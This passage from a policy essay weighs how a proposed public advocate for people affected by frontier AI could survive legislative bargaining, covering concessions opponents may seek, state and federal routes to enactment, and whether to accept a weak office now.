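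The mandate doesn't fully answer Ball's objection. If non-union paralegals were about to lose their jobs, they would count as unrepresented too, so the office would have clients on both sides. Ball would rather let developers opt in to oversight by competing private bodies, in return for protection from lawsuits over how customers misuse their models. An advocate could still be useful in that system, because the government would have to authorize the private bodies, and someone should tell it when one is too lenient.

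### Concessions that opponents may seek

Companies that can't stop a bill will probably try to weaken the office. The table covers six changes they might ask for.

| Concession | What the office would lose | What could partly replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment rights only | The power to question witnesses and object to settlements | Written questions that the regulator must put to the developer |
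| No compelled disclosure | Records that the regulator never requested | Automatic copies of the regulator's file and of evaluators' full reports |
| No appeal | Its main remedy when the regulator ignores its evidence | A duty on the regulator to answer in writing, and money for an affected person's own appeal |
| Yearly funding | Protection from a hostile budget committee | A reserve large enough to run the office for a year |
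| Sunset date | Experienced staff, who may leave before the office closes | A later date, linked to the expiry of something companies want |
| Override of state advocates | Offices that the president can't control | A right for state advocates to appear in federal proceedings |

How much each concession weakens the advocate depends on the rest of the law. In most federal rulemakings, all anyone gets is the right to comment, so an advocate under the FRONTIER Act would lose little by accepting that limit there. The same limit would weaken the advocate much more in a release case, where it might need to question the developer's engineer under oath.

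A sponsor who has to choose should keep the office's access to the regulator's file and its right of appeal, and give up the separate power to demand documents. Losing that power is tolerable if the regulator demands good records and has to share them with the office. Losing the right of appeal as well is much worse, because the office could then have neither good evidence nor a remedy.

An office that relies on yearly funding can be underfunded even when both parties support it. Ball gives the example of the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls had supporters in both parties, but Congress didn't give the bureau enough money to enforce them properly.

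A sunset date, after which the office closes unless legislators renew it, can be reasonable for an experiment. Three years, the period in the Great American AI Act draft, would be too short. If hiring staff, the first big case and its appeal each took a year, the office would close just as the court ruled on the appeal. The period should be at least six years and start when the head of the office starts work, so that a president can't use up half of it by leaving the post empty.

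The draft's auditing rules and its freeze on state laws would expire together, which is a useful idea for designing an advocate. If the advocate's office expired at the same time as a federal override of state laws, companies that wanted to keep the override would have a reason to support renewing the office too.

The override is the most dangerous concession because it could leave people with no advocate. Khan warns that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal system is ready to replace them. Similarly, state advocate offices might lose their proceedings in 2027 while the federal office was still looking for a director. An override should therefore take effect only after the federal office has staff and a proceeding to join. It should also exempt utility cases so that existing advocates can keep arguing about data centers.

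Supporters can offer to exempt startups while giving up almost nothing. Anthropic's framework covers only large models and developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. An advocate for people affected by frontier AI could accept similar limits and answer most of Sacks's objection.

Concessions are worth making only if they win enough support, and those made in 1978 didn't. Leading the Future's donors may be as hard to satisfy as the opponents were then. Anthropic is a better prospect because it already accepts outside evaluators and has promised to revise its bill. Supporters should ask Anthropic to endorse a specific text before they remove anything from their own.

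### Routes to enactment

For an advocate starting in one state, New York is a better choice than the six states where Democrats have just gained full control. Its new AI office can write rules, and an advocate could comment on them from the beginning. The six states are promising because Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that Democratic governments with a weak hold on power were the most likely to create utility advocates. But nobody knows whether this applies to AI, and these states may not have AI proceedings for an advocate to join. New York and California have more proceedings, but Democrats have governed both for years, so by the same theory they have less reason to protect their policies from a successor. A federal override remains the main risk.

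A legislature could extend an existing office, such as a utility advocate, which already has lawyers, a budget and the right to appear before a commission. The office could be allowed to hire AI specialists within months, whereas a new office might take years to establish. But electricity customers usually fund the utility advocate, and they could fairly object to paying for a dispute about an AI model's biology tests. The advocate would also have to choose between working on a rate case that affects every household and a model release that its staff barely understood. Extending an office works better when the AI is used in that office's own field. An insurance advocate, for example, could hire an engineer to check whether an insurer's model overcharges some customers.

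An office can also take up AI without any new law. New York City's Public Advocate published a report on AI regulation, *Artificially Inevitable*, in September 2026. Such publicity can build support, but it doesn't give anyone the right to file evidence with a regulator.

**Attaching the office to a wider AI law** is the most realistic federal route, since few members of Congress would spend months on a separate bill for a small office. Lori Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor. But the Democrats have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. Negotiators could also easily trade the office away in the final talks, because hardly anyone would vote against the whole bill for lack of an advocate. Sponsors should write the office into the sections on rules and licenses, so that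 removing it means reopening several parts of the text.

A public advocate could begin as a pilot, but it would need a statute that let it join one kind of proceeding, such as the licensing of auditors, for a few years. Lenhart's proposed program for people affected by automated decisions could also start as a pilot, though its members would advise officials rather than oppose them. The temporary rail office of the 1970s is a mixed precedent, because its work persuaded Congress to create a permanent office, which soon failed. Companies might behave unusually well during a pilot and wait for it to end.

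These routes can be combined. A state could create an office in 2027 while supporters in Congress try to amend whichever AI bill is advancing with one sentence giving state advocates the right to take part in federal AI proceedings. That sentence would create no new agency and cost the federal government almost nothing, so it would avoid the two objections that business groups used most effectively in 1978.

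### A weak office now or a stronger one later

Suppose Congress would agree today to a weak office that would do a fifth as much good as a strong one. Over ten years, it would do as much good as a strong office would in two. If supporters refused it and waited two years for a 25% chance of a strong office, the benefit would be the same on average, because a quarter of the remaining eight years is two.

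These made-up numbers produce a tie, so the choice depends on what the weak office leads to. A weak office can publish its cases, show what it lacked and find allies who want it to continue. New Brunswick, for example, is replacing its public intervener with a stronger office. But a weak office also lets opponents say that the public already has a representative. The aviation office of the 1970s never gained the right to sue its regulator.

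If supporters have to accept a weaker office, they should accept a small budget before they accept missing legal rights. An office with five employees and full rights can grow when a legislature gives it more money, but adding a right of appeal to an office with 50 employees requires a new law, which opponents can block.

Supporters of a public advocate should refuse a weak office if it comes with an immediate override of state law, because they would give up laws that already apply to developers and the chance to create stronger advocates in the states.
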